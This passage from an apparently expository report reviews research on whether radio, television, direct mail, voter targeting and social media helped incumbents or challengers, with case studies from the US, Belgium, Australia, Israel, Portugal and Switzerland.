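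Roosevelt's most famous critic on the radio was Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest from Michigan whose programme drew 30 million listeners a week. Coughlin supported Roosevelt at first, but by 1936 he was attacking him in broadcasts that mixed populism with anti-Semitism and sympathy for fascism. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, found that these attacks reduced Roosevelt's share of the vote in that year's presidential election. The effect was larger among Catholics and lasted after Coughlin left the air.

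Wang compared places where hills and valleys made Coughlin's signal stronger or weaker for reasons unrelated to politics. Wang estimates that a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a typical difference between places, lowered Roosevelt's vote share by about two percentage points. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*, Wang put the persuasion rate at about 28%, compared with 11% for Fox News and 6 to 20% in most studies of news media. The persuasion rate is a rough measure, but a gap this wide suggests that Coughlin was unusually persuasive.

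Coughlin still failed to remove the president. He joined other populists in backing a third-party candidate, who "failed spectacularly" (Finn 2016, *Charles Coughlin*). Roosevelt won about 61% of the popular vote, so losing a few points in the places where Coughlin was heard best did not change the outcome.

Radio could help both Roosevelt and Coughlin because it gave each a different advantage. Roosevelt had policies to announce and money to spend, and people learned about both from the radio. Coughlin held no office, but his popular programme gave him a national audience that a parish priest could never have reached in person. Strömberg compared counties with more and fewer radio listeners, who could hear the president as well as his critics, while Wang compared places with better and worse reception of Coughlin's broadcasts. The two studies therefore do not contradict each other, but their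 results cannot be added up to find radio's net effect on Roosevelt.

Coughlin's position was also less secure than the president's, and in 1942 his church silenced him. PBS's *The Father Coughlin Story* (2022) reports that he later said the public would have backed him if he had resisted, but that he "didn't have the heart left". Roosevelt's government did not run the stations that carried Roosevelt's critics, whereas German radio worked against the Nazis before 1933 but helped them once they controlled it.

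### Famous cases and ordinary ones

Researchers are more likely to study a medium's role in upheavals than in decades when little changed. Printing was almost seventy years old when Luther circulated his theses, and for most of that time the Church had been one of printers' best customers. An observer in 1510 could reasonably have concluded that the press favoured incumbents.

Rubin's main estimates exclude Italy, which took up printing early and stayed Catholic, along with Spain, England and Scandinavia. The cities within each of these regions all had the same religion, and the method only works where some cities converted and others did not. The 29-point effect therefore applies to places where the outcome was in doubt, mostly in the Holy Roman Empire, where power was divided among many princes and cities. Printing might have helped challengers much less in a more unified state.

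Coughlin attracted both an audience and a study because he was exceptional. If most political broadcasters of the 1930s persuaded almost nobody, research on him would not reveal it. His persuasion rate is therefore better evidence of what a gifted speaker could achieve with radio than of radio's usual effect.

The comparisons within each case can still be valid. Presses could have made German cities more likely to turn Protestant even if scholars chose to study the Reformation because it was famous. But we cannot estimate how often a new medium weakens those in power from a handful of famous cases. They probably exaggerate the frequency, because when a medium quietly strengthens an incumbent, there is no upheaval for scholars to investigate.

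The American newspaper research is a better guide to the ordinary case because it covers newspaper openings and closings over many decades, whether or not they had major consequences. It found no effect on party votes and no clear effect on incumbents. But it measures the effect of one more paper in a country that already had many, which may have been much smaller than the effect of the first newspapers. A forecast for a new technology should start by assuming a small effect on who holds power. The Reformation is evidence that a much larger effect is possible where independent suppliers compete and no single authority can control them all.

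## Did television entrench incumbents?

Television reached most American homes in the 1950s, and in the 1960s sitting members of the US House of Representatives began to win by much larger margins. *The Incumbent in the Living Room* (Prior, 2006) estimates that holding a House seat added 2 or 3 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote in the early 1950s and about 8 in the late 1960s, and argues that television caused part of the increase.

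Most of television's expansion came a decade before the jump in incumbents' votes, so the dates match less closely than they first appear to. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, approved no new stations between 1948 and 1952. After approvals resumed, the number of House districts with at least one station jumped from 158 in 1952 to 287 in 1954, out of about 430. It then rose more slowly, reaching 346 by 1970.

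Prior explains the delay by arguing that people were slow to use television for news. In 1954, 71% of Americans read a newspaper almost every day, while only 39% watched television news that often. Television became their main source of news only in the mid-1960s. This explanation is plausible, but after a ten-year delay, something else that changed in the 1960s could have caused the jump in the incumbency advantage.

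### Free airtime

The national networks ignored most House members, but local stations had small news budgets, and the FCC expected them to broadcast some news and public affairs. Films supplied by members were a cheap way to do this. Congress had its own studio, where a member could make a five-minute film for about $12, when a commercial studio might have charged several hundred. Members sent the films home, and stations ran them as programmes or included them in the evening news. By 1964, about 300 members used the studio regularly. Stations ran the films by choice, unlike in Russia, where the government later controlled what stations showed.

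Stations had to drop a member's free programmes once she formally entered the next election, but by then she had a long head start, and stations could still use her short clips in their newscasts. In 1965, about 40% of homes with a television in the 100 largest markets watched the early local news on an average weekday. In surveys between 1958 and 1968, 44% of people could recall their House member's name, compared with 27% who could name the challenger in a contested race.

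### The cost of buying airtime

Television may also have protected incumbents by making it expensive to run against them. A station charges for its whole audience, including viewers who cannot vote in the race. Suppose a $1,000 advertisement reaches 100,000 viewers spread evenly over ten House districts. Only 10,000 live in the candidate's district, so she pays 10 cents for each constituent. If all 100,000 lived there, she would pay 1 cent. Both candidates face the same price, but a well-funded incumbent can afford it, while a poorer challenger may have to stay off the air.

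Two findings fit this argument. *Television Markets and Congressional Elections* (Campbell, Alford and Henry, 1984) found that challengers did better where the television market matched the district. Prior found that television helped incumbents more when their local stations also served many other districts. But free news coverage could also explain both results, because a newsroom that serves ten districts has little airtime for ten unknown challengers.

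The cost of advertising is also a weak explanation for the rise in the 1960s. Thirty-second commercials were still uncommon in the 1950s, when members of Congress often bought blocks of up to 15 minutes. Cost probably mattered more in later decades, once short commercials were a normal part of campaigns. It is a barrier only where campaigns have to buy airtime, and Brazil and Mexico instead allotted time to candidates or parties.

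### Evidence from House districts

Prior tested the effect of television with both surveys and election results. Using surveys from 1958 to 1970, he compared voters in districts with different numbers of stations, adjusting for factors such as age, race, town size and the incumbent's seniority. Among people with eight years of schooling or less, the estimated chance of voting for the incumbent was 56% in a district with no station and 64% in one with three. For people with an average education, television made almost no difference.

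Less-educated people also knew more about the incumbent where there were more stations, but no more about the challenger. The effect on votes was strongest among those who followed the campaign mainly on television, and Prior found no such difference between heavy and light users of newspapers or radio. These details strengthen the case for television. Larger congressional staffs, for example, might have won votes for incumbents, but they would not obviously have done so mainly among less-educated television viewers.

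For the election results, Prior compared incumbents with candidates for open seats and estimated how much larger the incumbents' advantage was in districts with more television stations. In the average district, television added half a point or less to that advantage through most of the 1950s and 2.8 points in 1968, though the 1968 figure has a wide margin of error, from about 1 point to 4.6. Between 1966 and 1970, television accounted for a quarter to a third of the incumbency advantage.

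The main weakness of both tests is that they compare different districts at the same time. Districts with many stations were more urban, and their voters may have been changing for other reasons. Prior adjusted for the size of the district and whether it was in the South, but could not adjust for every difference. Comparing each district before and after its first station arrived would have been a better test, but redistricting and uncontested races left too few usable cases. *Television and Voter Turnout* (Gentzkow 2006) did use the fact that television reached some cities more than ten years later than others, but to study turnout. At least House members do not seem to have influenced where television stations opened, unlike Brazilian politicians with community radio.

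### Evidence from across state lines

*Television and the Incumbency Advantage in U.S. Elections* (Ansolabehere, Snowberg and Snyder, 2006) uses the fact that television markets cross state borders. The Niskanen Center's *Can TV News Keep Politics Local?*, an interview with the political scientist Daniel Moskowitz, illustrates the idea with two neighbouring Ohio counties. Viewers in Mercer County see plenty of news about Ohio's office-holders, while those in Van Wert County mostly see news about Indiana's. If coverage helps incumbents, Ohio's governor and senators should do better in Mercer than in Van Wert, once other differences are taken into account.

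Ansolabehere and colleagues made this kind of comparison for US Senate and governors' races from the 1950s through the 1990s. The effect they found was small, inconsistent in direction, and indistinguishable from zero.

### Do the two studies conflict?

The studies cover different offices. House challengers tend to be less experienced than Senate challengers, and Prior's explanation depends on House challengers being nearly invisible. Television may inform voters about both candidates in a Senate race but only about the incumbent in a House race.

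Television may also help some senators and governors while hurting others. In the Niskanen Center interview, Moskowitz reports that people who receive in-state television know more about their senators and governor. They are also 2 to 3 points more likely to split their vote between parties for president and senator, and 4 to 5 points more likely to do so for president and governor. These effects are large, since only 8% to 9% of voters split their tickets in the elections Moskowitz studied. But voters who judge a governor separately from the president may vote her out. An average effect near zero on incumbents' votes could therefore hide gains for some and losses for others, as it could with newspapers.

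The periods differ too. Prior's data stop in 1970, and he expected the effect to fade after that as local news turned towards crime and celebrities, stations had less need of cheap political films, and cable gave viewers something else to watch. An effect confined to House races in the 1960s would be hard to see in an average that runs to the 1990s.

The hardest difference to explain away is that Prior counted the stations in a district, while Ansolabehere and colleagues compared places that all had television but whose viewers saw different politicians on it. If television helped incumbents indirectly, perhaps by weakening voters' attachment to parties, only Prior's method would detect it. But Prior's own explanation is that voters saw the incumbent on the screen, and the cross-border comparison tests that explanation directly.

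Prior replies that nobody can verify how much less coverage incumbents received from out-of-state stations in the early decades. He adds that advertising on those stations may favour incumbents, who can better afford to pay for viewers in another state. A senator might then lose free coverage in a border county but gain because her opponent doesn't advertise there. The two effects could cancel out, although it would be a coincidence if they did so for both offices over several decades. Television probably gave House members a modest boost in the 1960s, but there is no good evidence that it did the same for senators or governors.

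### Other causes of the rise

Television cannot have been the main cause of incumbents' growing advantage, because the advantage also grew in offices that television rarely covered. Ansolabehere and Snyder (2002), in *The Incumbency Advantage in U.S. Elections*, studied elections from 1942 to 2000 for Congress and for state offices from governor to auditor. They compared the votes of each party's incumbents with those of its other candidates in the same state and year. The average advantage was about 2 points in the 1940s and 1950s, 4 in the 1960s, 6 in the 1970s and 8 by the 1990s.

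By the 1980s and 1990s, even minor officials such as auditors and treasurers had an incumbency advantage of about 6 points. Senators and governors had a larger one, of 9 to 10 points, so television could have added to a general rise. But prominent offices differ from obscure ones in many ways besides coverage.

The same comparison weakens several rival explanations. Some scholars blamed redistricting, which lets legislators draw safer seats, but senators and governors run statewide and their advantage grew just as much. Others blamed weaker challengers, but Ansolabehere and Snyder's estimates of the incumbency advantage changed by at most a percentage point when they accounted for challengers' political experience. Challengers for statewide office had also not become less experienced.

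Staff resources remain a possible cause. Members of Congress gained more staff to solve constituents' problems with the government, which gave voters a reason to keep a member from the other party. But this would explain the whole pattern only if state treasurers and auditors had gained similar resources. Prior sees television and constituency service as complementary, since a member who helps constituents benefits more if other voters hear about it.

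Television may have added to incumbents' votes without entrenching them, because a larger incumbency advantage did not always make incumbents safer. The share of House races in which the Democrat won between 45% and 55% of the vote fell from 27% in the 1940s and 1950s to 16% in the 1980s and 1990s. In statewide races, where the incumbency advantage also grew, the share barely changed, from 41% to 39%. Ansolabehere and Snyder also found that local results became less predictable in the 1960s and 1970s, which helps explain the steady risk of defeat that *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* reports for House incumbents.

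### How the advantage shrank

The strength of party loyalty is the explanation that best fits the whole period. *It's Nothing Personal* (Jacobson, 2015) reports survey data in which the share of party supporters who voted for their own party's House candidate fell by 16 points between 1956 and 1980, then recovered to 90% by 2012, matching its earlier peak. The incumbency advantage moved in the opposite direction, rising until the 1980s and then falling to between 3.0 and 3.7 points in 2014. FairVote estimates that it was 1.1 points in 2024.

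In every presidential election from 1972 to 1992, more than 14% of voters chose their own party's presidential candidate but the other party's House incumbent. In 2012, only 6% did. Democratic incumbents won 78 Republican-leaning districts in 1972, while in 2014 only five incumbents from either party won a district that leaned toward the other party.

Ansolabehere and Snyder had doubted that weaker party ties caused the rise in the incumbency advantage. In their data, incumbency was no more valuable in offices where party mattered less, and party loyalty began to recover while the average advantage was still growing. Jacobson's case is stronger for the House, where the advantage grew as party loyalty fell and shrank as loyalty recovered. This correlation does not show which caused the other, but party-line voting also increased in presidential elections, and a House member's personal appeal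 can hardly explain that.

The link between the incumbency advantage and national politics is also much older than television. *Nationalization and the Incumbency Advantage* (2019) traces fluctuations in the advantage back to before the Civil War. *Evidence for a scale invariant relationship* (LeVeck and Nail, 2016) studies the link from 1866 onwards.

Television no longer gives House members the free exposure that Prior described. *House Members on the News*, which uses two years of broadcast transcripts, finds that members receive little local coverage outside election campaigns. In competitive races, incumbents get only slightly more coverage than their challengers.

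Incumbents' advantage in raising money has shrunk as well. In *Do Incumbents Still Enjoy a Financial Advantage?*, Myers, Silfa and colleagues (2025) compared parties that barely won a seat in Congress with parties that barely lost one. Up to 2010, winning raised a party's share of donations in the next race by 24 percentage points, but after 2010 the gain was about 15 points. Among individual donors it fell from 14 points to less than 3, while among corporate political action committees, which donate on behalf of businesses, it grew from 49 points to about 65. A challenger who appeals to individual donors can now afford television more easily, but one who needs business money is at a greater disadvantage than before.

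The decline of the personal advantage did the most harm to incumbents in districts that favoured the other party. In 2008, 17 Democrats won Republican-held seats in districts that favoured Republicans. Sixteen of them ran again in 2010, and all lost. Democrats had relied for decades on members who could win in such districts, so Jacobson concluded in 2015 that stronger party voting had given Republicans a firm grip on the House, but Democrats won it back in 2018.

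## Did direct mail, voter databases and targeted online ads favour the better-funded side?

Unlike television, direct mail and online ads let a campaign pay to reach only the people it wants, which should help candidates with little money. But deciding whom to reach takes data, analysts and experiments, and a richer campaign can buy more of all three.

### How targeting works

A campaign starts with the voter file, the official list of registered voters. In the United States it usually gives each person's name, address, age and which elections they voted in, but never how they voted. Campaigns add phone numbers, consumer data and notes from earlier canvassing. Most candidates can get the official list, but the notes belong to parties and to politicians who have run before, so a newcomer without party support doesn't have them.

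Analysts then give each voter a score. They might ask 5,000 people whom they support and use patterns in the answers to predict the views of everyone else in the state. Suppose one voter has a 90% chance of supporting the Democrat but only a 30% chance of voting. The Democratic campaign would remind her to vote. Another voter, who is certain to vote and has a 50% chance of supporting the Democrat, looks like a good target for persuasion, though her score may only mean that the analysts lack useful information about her, and she could be a firm Republican.

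The third step is choosing a message. A small campaign can do this by instinct, but testing the message costs more. *How a Direct Mail Test in New Jersey Helped Sway Voters*, in the trade publication Campaigns & Elections, describes an experiment by the Center for Campaign Innovation, a Republican-aligned group. The researchers picked people who had voted in 2024 but not in the previous midterm election. They sent one group a standard reminder to vote, another a message about election integrity, and a third a message urging them to keep up their voting "streak". They set a fourth group aside.

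Tests need many people when effects are small. A campaign needs about 39,000 people in each group to distinguish a one-point effect on the vote from chance if it knows nothing else about them. Asking people beforehand how they plan to vote reduces that number, but many state legislative districts are still too small for a useful test.

Finally, the campaign revises its list to focus on people like those who responded. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that Working America, a canvassing organisation with trade union backing, used early experiments to find groups of persuadable voters. In one state, targeting these groups gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, past experience and intuition. Few candidates can afford to run large experiments months before an election, so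 testing and revising favour big campaigns, parties and outside groups.

### Who decides what campaigns know?

In *Hacking the Electorate* (2015), the political scientist Eitan Hersh argues that campaigns know much less about individual voters than talk of "big data" suggests. Their best information comes from public records, and state law determines what those records contain. Some states register voters by party, and several southern states record race. Elsewhere campaigns have to guess, often wrongly. Consumer data, such as what people buy, adds little.

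Elected politicians write the laws on what officials record about voters and who may see it, so incumbents help decide what every campaign can know. This gives them a conflict of interest, but it doesn't mean more public data always helps them. After the disputed 2000 presidential election, Congress required each state to keep a single computerised list of voters, which made the data easier for any candidate to use. Closing those lists to campaigns would probably hurt newcomers most, because parties and experienced politicians could still use their own records.

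### Who used each tool first?

Conservatives outside the Republican leadership led the way in political direct mail. The fundraiser Richard Viguerie started in the 1960s by copying from public records the names of about 12,500 donors to Barry Goldwater's failed presidential campaign. In 1974 Congress limited individual donations to federal candidates to $1,000 per election, which made long lists of small donors more valuable. By 1980 the National Conservative Political Action Committee, which raised its money by mail, could campaign against six liberal Democratic senators. Four lost, but Ronald Reagan won the presidency easily that year and Republicans gained 12 Senate seats, so some or all of the four might have lost anyway.

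Online fundraising also solved an outsider's money problem, but it did not win him enough votes. Howard Dean, a former governor of Vermont, was little known nationally when he sought the Democratic presidential nomination for 2004. Small online donations helped him raise more than any of his rivals in 2003, but he came third in Iowa, the first contest, and soon dropped out.

An incumbent, President George W. Bush, used detailed voter modelling before outsiders did. His 2004 re-election campaign combined voter files with consumer data. Barack Obama's campaign used both modelling and online fundraising in 2008, when he was a first-term senator running against better-known opponents. By 2012 he was the incumbent, and his campaign employed dozens of analysts to score voters and test messages. The Republicans then spent heavily to catch up, and by 2016 both parties had large national databases.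 Online fundraising took longer to spread. Democrats had a shared donation platform, ActBlue, from 2004, but Republicans did not launch their equivalent, WinRed, until 2019.

The political scientist Rachel Gibson has proposed a cycle that fits much of this history. According to the summary in *The coming of age for paid digital campaigning* (Vanden Eynde, Put and Maddens, 2022), challengers experiment with a new tool while it is cheap and simple. Specialists then make it more powerful and expensive, which favours incumbents and richer candidates, until another new tool restarts the cycle. If Gibson is right, researchers who study the same tool a few years apart may reach opposite conclusions about who benefits from it.

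### Online advertising in Belgium

Vanden Eynde and his co-authors tested whether challengers rely more on paid digital tools, using the official spending declarations of 1,798 candidates in Belgium's 2019 federal election. Belgium bans election advertising on television and radio and limits what each candidate may spend. It had also banned online ads until the 2019 election, so it was probably still in the experimental part of Gibson's cycle.

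Among candidates who spent anything on their campaigns, 89% of incumbents and 76% of challengers bought digital tools, which included email campaigns and websites as well as ads. These figures are unadjusted, and incumbents had far more to spend, an average of €25,618 compared with €3,789.

The result reversed when Vanden Eynde and colleagues compared candidates with similar budgets and legal spending limits. An incumbent's odds of buying digital tools were then 0.41 times a challenger's. If a challenger had a 76% chance of buying them, a similar incumbent's chance would be about 56%. Among candidates who bought them, incumbents spent 13% of their budgets on them and challengers spent 16%.

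Vanden Eynde and his co-authors see this as strong support for equalization. It shows that challengers were more willing to rely on a cheap new tool, but incumbents still spent more on it. At the average budgets, an incumbent's 13% is about €3,300, while a challenger's 16% is about €600.

The study also measures spending, not votes. An earlier version, *The Coming of Age of Paid Digital Campaigning* by Put and Vanden Eynde, found that candidates who spent a larger share of their budgets online did better in the election, though this may be because better campaigners went online sooner.

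### Facebook and television in the United States

*Political Advertising Online and Offline* (Fowler, Franz and colleagues, 2020) examined candidates' ads on Facebook and television in the 2018 US elections, from governors and senators down to state legislators. Of the 7,298 candidates who advertised, 6,024 used only Facebook, 1,032 used both and 242 used only television. Close to 40% of state legislative candidates advertised on Facebook, compared with fewer than 10% on television. In these races, challengers were more likely than incumbents to use Facebook.

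This is partly because a candidate advertising on Facebook need not pay to reach viewers outside her district. Fowler and her co-authors estimate that congressional candidates spent about the same on Facebook and television where the television market overlapped very little with the district, but about $890,000 less on Facebook where the two matched perfectly. Online ads therefore removed some of the wasted spending that may have kept poorer challengers off television.

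Facebook helped more candidates advertise, but did less to even out spending between them. Candidates as a whole spent about ten times as much on television as on Facebook. The gap between a candidate's television and Facebook spending was somewhat larger for incumbents than for challengers, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

Many Facebook ads also had a main goal other than persuasion. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Campaigns' Facebook Ad Use Depends on Timing, Goals* reports that, among the ads of 24 US Senate candidates in 2018, 35% aimed mainly to persuade, 31% to collect contact details or other sign-ups, and 21% to raise donations. Fowler and colleagues found that candidates' Facebook ads were more partisan than their own television ads and less likely to discuss policy, as one would expect of messages meant for supporters.

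Fundraising ads work best for people who are already famous. The incumbent senator Lindsey Graham put 93% of his Facebook budget, more than $7 million, into these ads, according to the *2020 Political Digital Advertising Report* by Tech for Campaigns, a campaign-technology group. Thousands of smaller campaigns could not use them efficiently. The same report argues that the internet helps lesser-known candidates break through, especially in primaries, where a small but committed group of voters can matter more. An obscure challenger who attracts activists across the country may therefore do well online, but most state legislative candidates will not.

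### Did campaign contact change votes?

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. Most of the experiments randomly assigned which voters received a real campaign's mail, phone calls, visits or ads. Their best guess is that contact within two months of a general election persuaded one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. There is less evidence on television and online ads than on mail and personal contact.

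Kalla and Broockman explain the result by arguing that by the last weeks of a campaign, people have already learned what they care to know from the media. Most also agree with their own party on the issues, so learning more about the candidates gives them little reason to switch. Opposing campaigns cancelling each other out cannot explain the result, because opponents did not know which voters the experimenters had chosen to contact. Saturation is also a poor explanation for the nine new experiments, which tested door-to-door canvassing, since most of the voters had no other visit aimed at persuading them.

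Contacting voters months before an election sometimes works, but the effect doesn't last. In January 2006, television ads for Rick Perry, the incumbent governor of Texas, raised his support by an estimated 5.4 points, but the effect had vanished when researchers measured it again later. In another experiment, an early mailing initially moved opinion by 3 points but had no detectable effect when measured again. A campaign that tests its messages in spring could therefore badly overestimate how many votes they will bring in November.

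Persuasion seems easier when voters can't rely on a party label. In referendums and similar ballot measures, campaign contact moved the vote by an average of about 3 points. The average for primaries was higher, at 4.5 points, but it rests on only seven estimates and its margin of error includes zero. This pattern fits the evidence from Mexico, where advertising helped parties that local voters knew less well.

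Only two of the experiments close to a general election found a clear effect. In one, the candidate knocked on doors in person. In the other, Todd Rogers and David Nickerson studied mail that told voters about an incumbent senator's record on abortion, which many of them had misunderstood. The mail went to people whom a survey had identified as likely to disagree with that record, and it raised support for the challenger by about 4 points. Targeting can therefore hurt an incumbent, but most people do not answer such surveys, so a campaign could not easily repeat this across a whole state.

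### How much does testing add?

Testing might help a campaign get more from its ads even if the average ad does little. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through the company Swayable. More than 500,000 people watched one of 617 campaign ads or an unrelated public service video, then said how they would vote. The data include every relevant test, so campaigns could not leave out ads that failed.

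The average ad moved people's stated vote by 2.3 points in 2018, and in 2020 by 1.2 points in races below the presidency and 0.8 points in the presidential race. It was common for an ad to be 50% better or worse than average. The standard deviation of the ads' true effects was 1.4 points in 2018, according to the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, and 0.5 and 0.3 points in the two sets of 2020 races.

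Neither academic theories nor consultants' rules of thumb predicted which ads would do best. Features that seemed to help in one election, such as a particular tone or kind of speaker, often made no difference in the next. A campaign therefore has to test its ads to find out which works best.

To see who gains most from this, Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical US Senate campaign. They assumed that ordinary television advertising wins one vote for every $200, that each new ad costs $15,000 to make, and that testing costs $2.50 per person. The best strategy was to spend roughly 10% to 13% of the advertising budget on making and testing different ads. The simulated gains were:

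| Advertising budget | Votes won without testing | Extra votes from testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | 6,581 |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | 40,197 |

Five times the money buys five times as many votes without ad testing and about six times as many with it, because the richer campaign can try more ads on more people and then show the best one more widely. Hewitt and his co-authors conclude that testing increases the influence of money in elections.

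This conclusion assumes that every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion between a survey and a real campaign, which nobody has properly tested. Ads have a far larger effect in surveys, so the simulation divides the survey results by about 100. If the ads that do best in surveys also fade fastest, testing is worth less than the table suggests.

The advantage also goes to the better-funded candidate, who is not always the incumbent. Swayable tested ads in 20 of the 36 House races that forecasters rated as toss-ups in 2022, up from 6 of 30 in 2018. In *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026*, Swayable says it ran tests for the great majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. Challengers in such races can often raise enough to pay for tests, but challengers in seats that look safe usually can't. Testing may therefore protect secure incumbents more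 than vulnerable ones.

### Why small effects limit the advantage

When a message persuades very few people, contacting many more voters than the other side wins few votes. Suppose one side contacts all million voters in an electorate and the other contacts none. If contact persuades one voter in 800, which is Kalla and Broockman's best guess, the first side gains 1,250 votes, or about 0.13% of the total. At their most optimistic estimate, it gains about 5,700, or 0.57%. No real campaign has such a complete advantage, so the usual benefit of contacting more people must be smaller.

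Better targeting does not raise this limit by much unless it finds people who are unusually easy to persuade. Working America seems to have found some, and its conversations produced 5.6 extra votes per 100, far above the average in other experiments. But Kalla and Broockman found that early testing identified such groups only in some elections. Conversations are also slow, and at Working America's rate, 10,000 of them would produce 560 extra votes.

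Hewitt's simulation gives a larger but still modest advantage. In a Senate race with 2.5 million voters, testing adds 15,197 votes to a $5 million campaign, or 0.6% of the total. That could decide a close race, but it could not save an unpopular incumbent or win a safe seat for a rich challenger.

These limits apply to changing people's minds in general elections. Targeting can also raise money and, as canvassing did in New Haven, get people to the polls, and a better-funded campaign can do more of both. Contact may persuade more people in a primary, where every candidate belongs to the same party and many are unknown. The richer side could therefore gain more from these tools in a primary than in a general election, but so could a little-known challenger who has raised enough money online to reach voters for the first time.

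## Did the web and social media level the field?

In the mid-1990s many scholars expected the internet to shift power from large parties to small ones. A campaign that couldn't afford television or a large voter database could still afford a web page, which carried its message to voters without going through journalists. Early evidence supported this view. Rachel Gibson and Stephen Ward studied the 1997 British general election and concluded that the internet did more than other media to equalize the exposure of parties' ideas.

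Michael Margolis and David Resnick rejected this hope in their book *Politics as Usual* (2000) and predicted normalization, in which the web would reinforce existing elites. Most studies over the next few years agreed. Gibson and McAllister note in *Normalising or Equalising Party Competition?* that large parties came to have better-designed websites, with more information and more ways to take part or give money.

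Margolis and his colleagues had also proposed a test in 1999 of whether the web equalizes competition. If it does, large parties' lead over small ones should be significantly smaller online than in the established news media. Few researchers applied the test, because most looked only at what happened online.

### Websites and social media in Australia

Gibson and McAllister used surveys of candidates at four Australian elections to find out who adopted each tool and whether it won votes. They compared the Greens, the largest minor party, with Labor and the conservative Liberal–National coalition. In 2001, 26% of Green candidates had a personal campaign website, compared with 41% for Labor and 56% for the coalition. By 2010, the share had risen to only 31% for the Greens, but to 69% for Labor and 83% for the coalition.

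A personal website needed design work and original content, but a Facebook page was free. In 2010, 62% of Green candidates used social networking sites, compared with just under half of the candidates from each larger side. The difference could be due to chance, but the Greens had at least caught up in their use of these sites.

Gibson and McAllister estimated the effect on votes by combining data from the 2007 and 2010 elections and allowing for incumbency, party workers and hours of ordinary campaigning. Labor candidates with a personal website won about 2.4 points more than those without one. Websites made no difference for the Greens, but Green candidates who used more social media tools did about 0.4 points better for each standard deviation of extra use. Coalition candidates who used more social media did 1.3 points worse.

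The coalition result casts doubt on the others. A Facebook page is unlikely to have driven voters away, and Gibson and McAllister suggest that candidates with little hope of winning may have turned to social media as a last resort. Similarly, Labor candidates with good websites may have done better because they ran better campaigns overall. Only 36% of Australian voters looked for election news online in 2010, so 2.4 points would be a remarkably large effect for one candidate's site.

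### Why the later studies disagree

Two studies of Facebook in Israel reached opposite conclusions about elections held two years apart. *Equalization versus Normalization* (Samuel-Azran, Yarchi and Wolfsfeld, 2015) compared the five leading candidates in 2013. Naftali Bennett, a first-time candidate, drew about as much engagement as the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Another newcomer, Yair Lapid, matched the leader of the opposition. *Normalizing or equalizing?* (Lev-On and Haleva-Amir, 2018) covered all the parties in the 2015 election and found that the dominant ones led on every measure, from number of fans to number of shares.

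Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers compared. Bennett and Lapid were new, but they were already among the five leading candidates, so the 2013 sample left out any newcomers with few followers. Lev-On and Haleva-Amir found that the gap was between parties that expected to win many seats and parties that did not, which puts a rising new party among the strong ones. Both results are consistent with popular politicians, new or old, also being popular on Facebook. If so, a newcomer's likes might reflect her rise without having caused it.

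In data from Portugal's 2022 election, the answer depends on how the parties are grouped. Machado (2024), in *Can't buy me love?*, analysed 1,383 Facebook posts by the parties in parliament during the last four weeks of the campaign. Parties founded after Facebook opened to the public in 2006 averaged 467 likes per post, compared with 334 for older parties, which supports equalization. But the five parties that spent most on their campaigns averaged 574 likes per post, compared with 123 for the other four, which supports normalization.

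| Party | New or older | Campaign spending | Likes per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists (governing) | Older | €3.39 million | 548 |
| Social Democrats | Older | €1.86 million | 680 |
| Chega | New | €0.62 million | 800 |
| Liberal Initiative | New | €0.60 million | 918 |
| Left Bloc | Older | €0.59 million | 88 |
| Communists and Greens | Older | €0.55 million | 188 |
| People's Party | Older | €0.30 million | 140 |
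| People-Animals-Nature (PAN) | New | €0.25 million | 82 |
| Livre | New | €0.06 million | 73 |

Chega, a far-right populist party, and the free-market Liberal Initiative account for much of both results, because they were new and among the five biggest spenders. The other two new parties had the fewest likes. Spending cannot fully explain the pattern, since the Left Bloc spent almost as much as the Liberal Initiative and got a tenth of the likes. Machado points to the unconventional and confrontational style of Chega and the Liberal Initiative. The governing Socialists got fewer likes per post than three of their rivals but won an outright majority.

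Swiss referendums allow a test close to the one Margolis proposed. Fischer and Gilardi (2023), in *Level Playing Field or Politics as Usual?*, studied all 91 national votes from 2010 to 2020 and compared the parties and groups that backed the government's position in each vote with those that opposed it. Swiss law bars both camps from campaigning on radio and television, so newspaper advertising is the main offline comparison.

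The government's side published more Facebook posts in 58 of the 91 campaigns, but it also had more organisations posting, an average of 46 per campaign against 27 for its opponents. After adjusting for differences between campaigns, Fischer and Gilardi estimate that opposing organisations each posted 32% more than those on the government's side and that their posts drew 35% more engagement.

The comparison with newspapers favours equalization. In campaigns over popular initiatives, which come from outside the government, the government's side bought more newspaper advertisements 71% of the time but published more Facebook posts only 59% of the time. Across all the votes, the two camps were more evenly matched on Facebook than in newspapers, especially from 2014. Cost is an obvious reason, since a quarter-page advertisement in the tabloid *Blick* cost 11,300 Swiss francs and a post cost nothing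 beyond staff time. But this comparison is between free posts and paid advertisements, and it measures the number of messages rather than their effect on votes.

Who benefits can also change from one election to the next. Gainous, Segal and Wagner (2018), in *Is the equalization/normalization lens dead?*, examined how US congressional candidates' reach on social media was related to their electoral success. In 2012 reach helped high-spending candidates more, but by 2016 it helped low-spending candidates more. We would expect the opposite if richer campaigns had steadily taken over the new medium, though a candidate's reach may again have been a sign of her popularity.

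### Twitter and campaign donations

Donations measure what a candidate gains online better than likes do, because she can spend them. In *Social Media and Political Contributions* (2020), Petrova, Sen and Yildirim studied 1,834 politicians who opened Twitter accounts between 2009 and 2014 and ran for the US Congress, comparing the donations each received just before and just after joining.

A candidate might join Twitter just as she steps up the rest of her campaign, so a rise in donations after joining would be weak evidence that Twitter caused it. Petrova and her co-authors therefore compared the rise in donations between states with high and low Twitter use. New rallies should bring in money in both kinds of state, but a Twitter account should help more where more people will see it. They also checked that candidates' spending, television advertising and news coverage did not rise more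 in high-use states when candidates joined.

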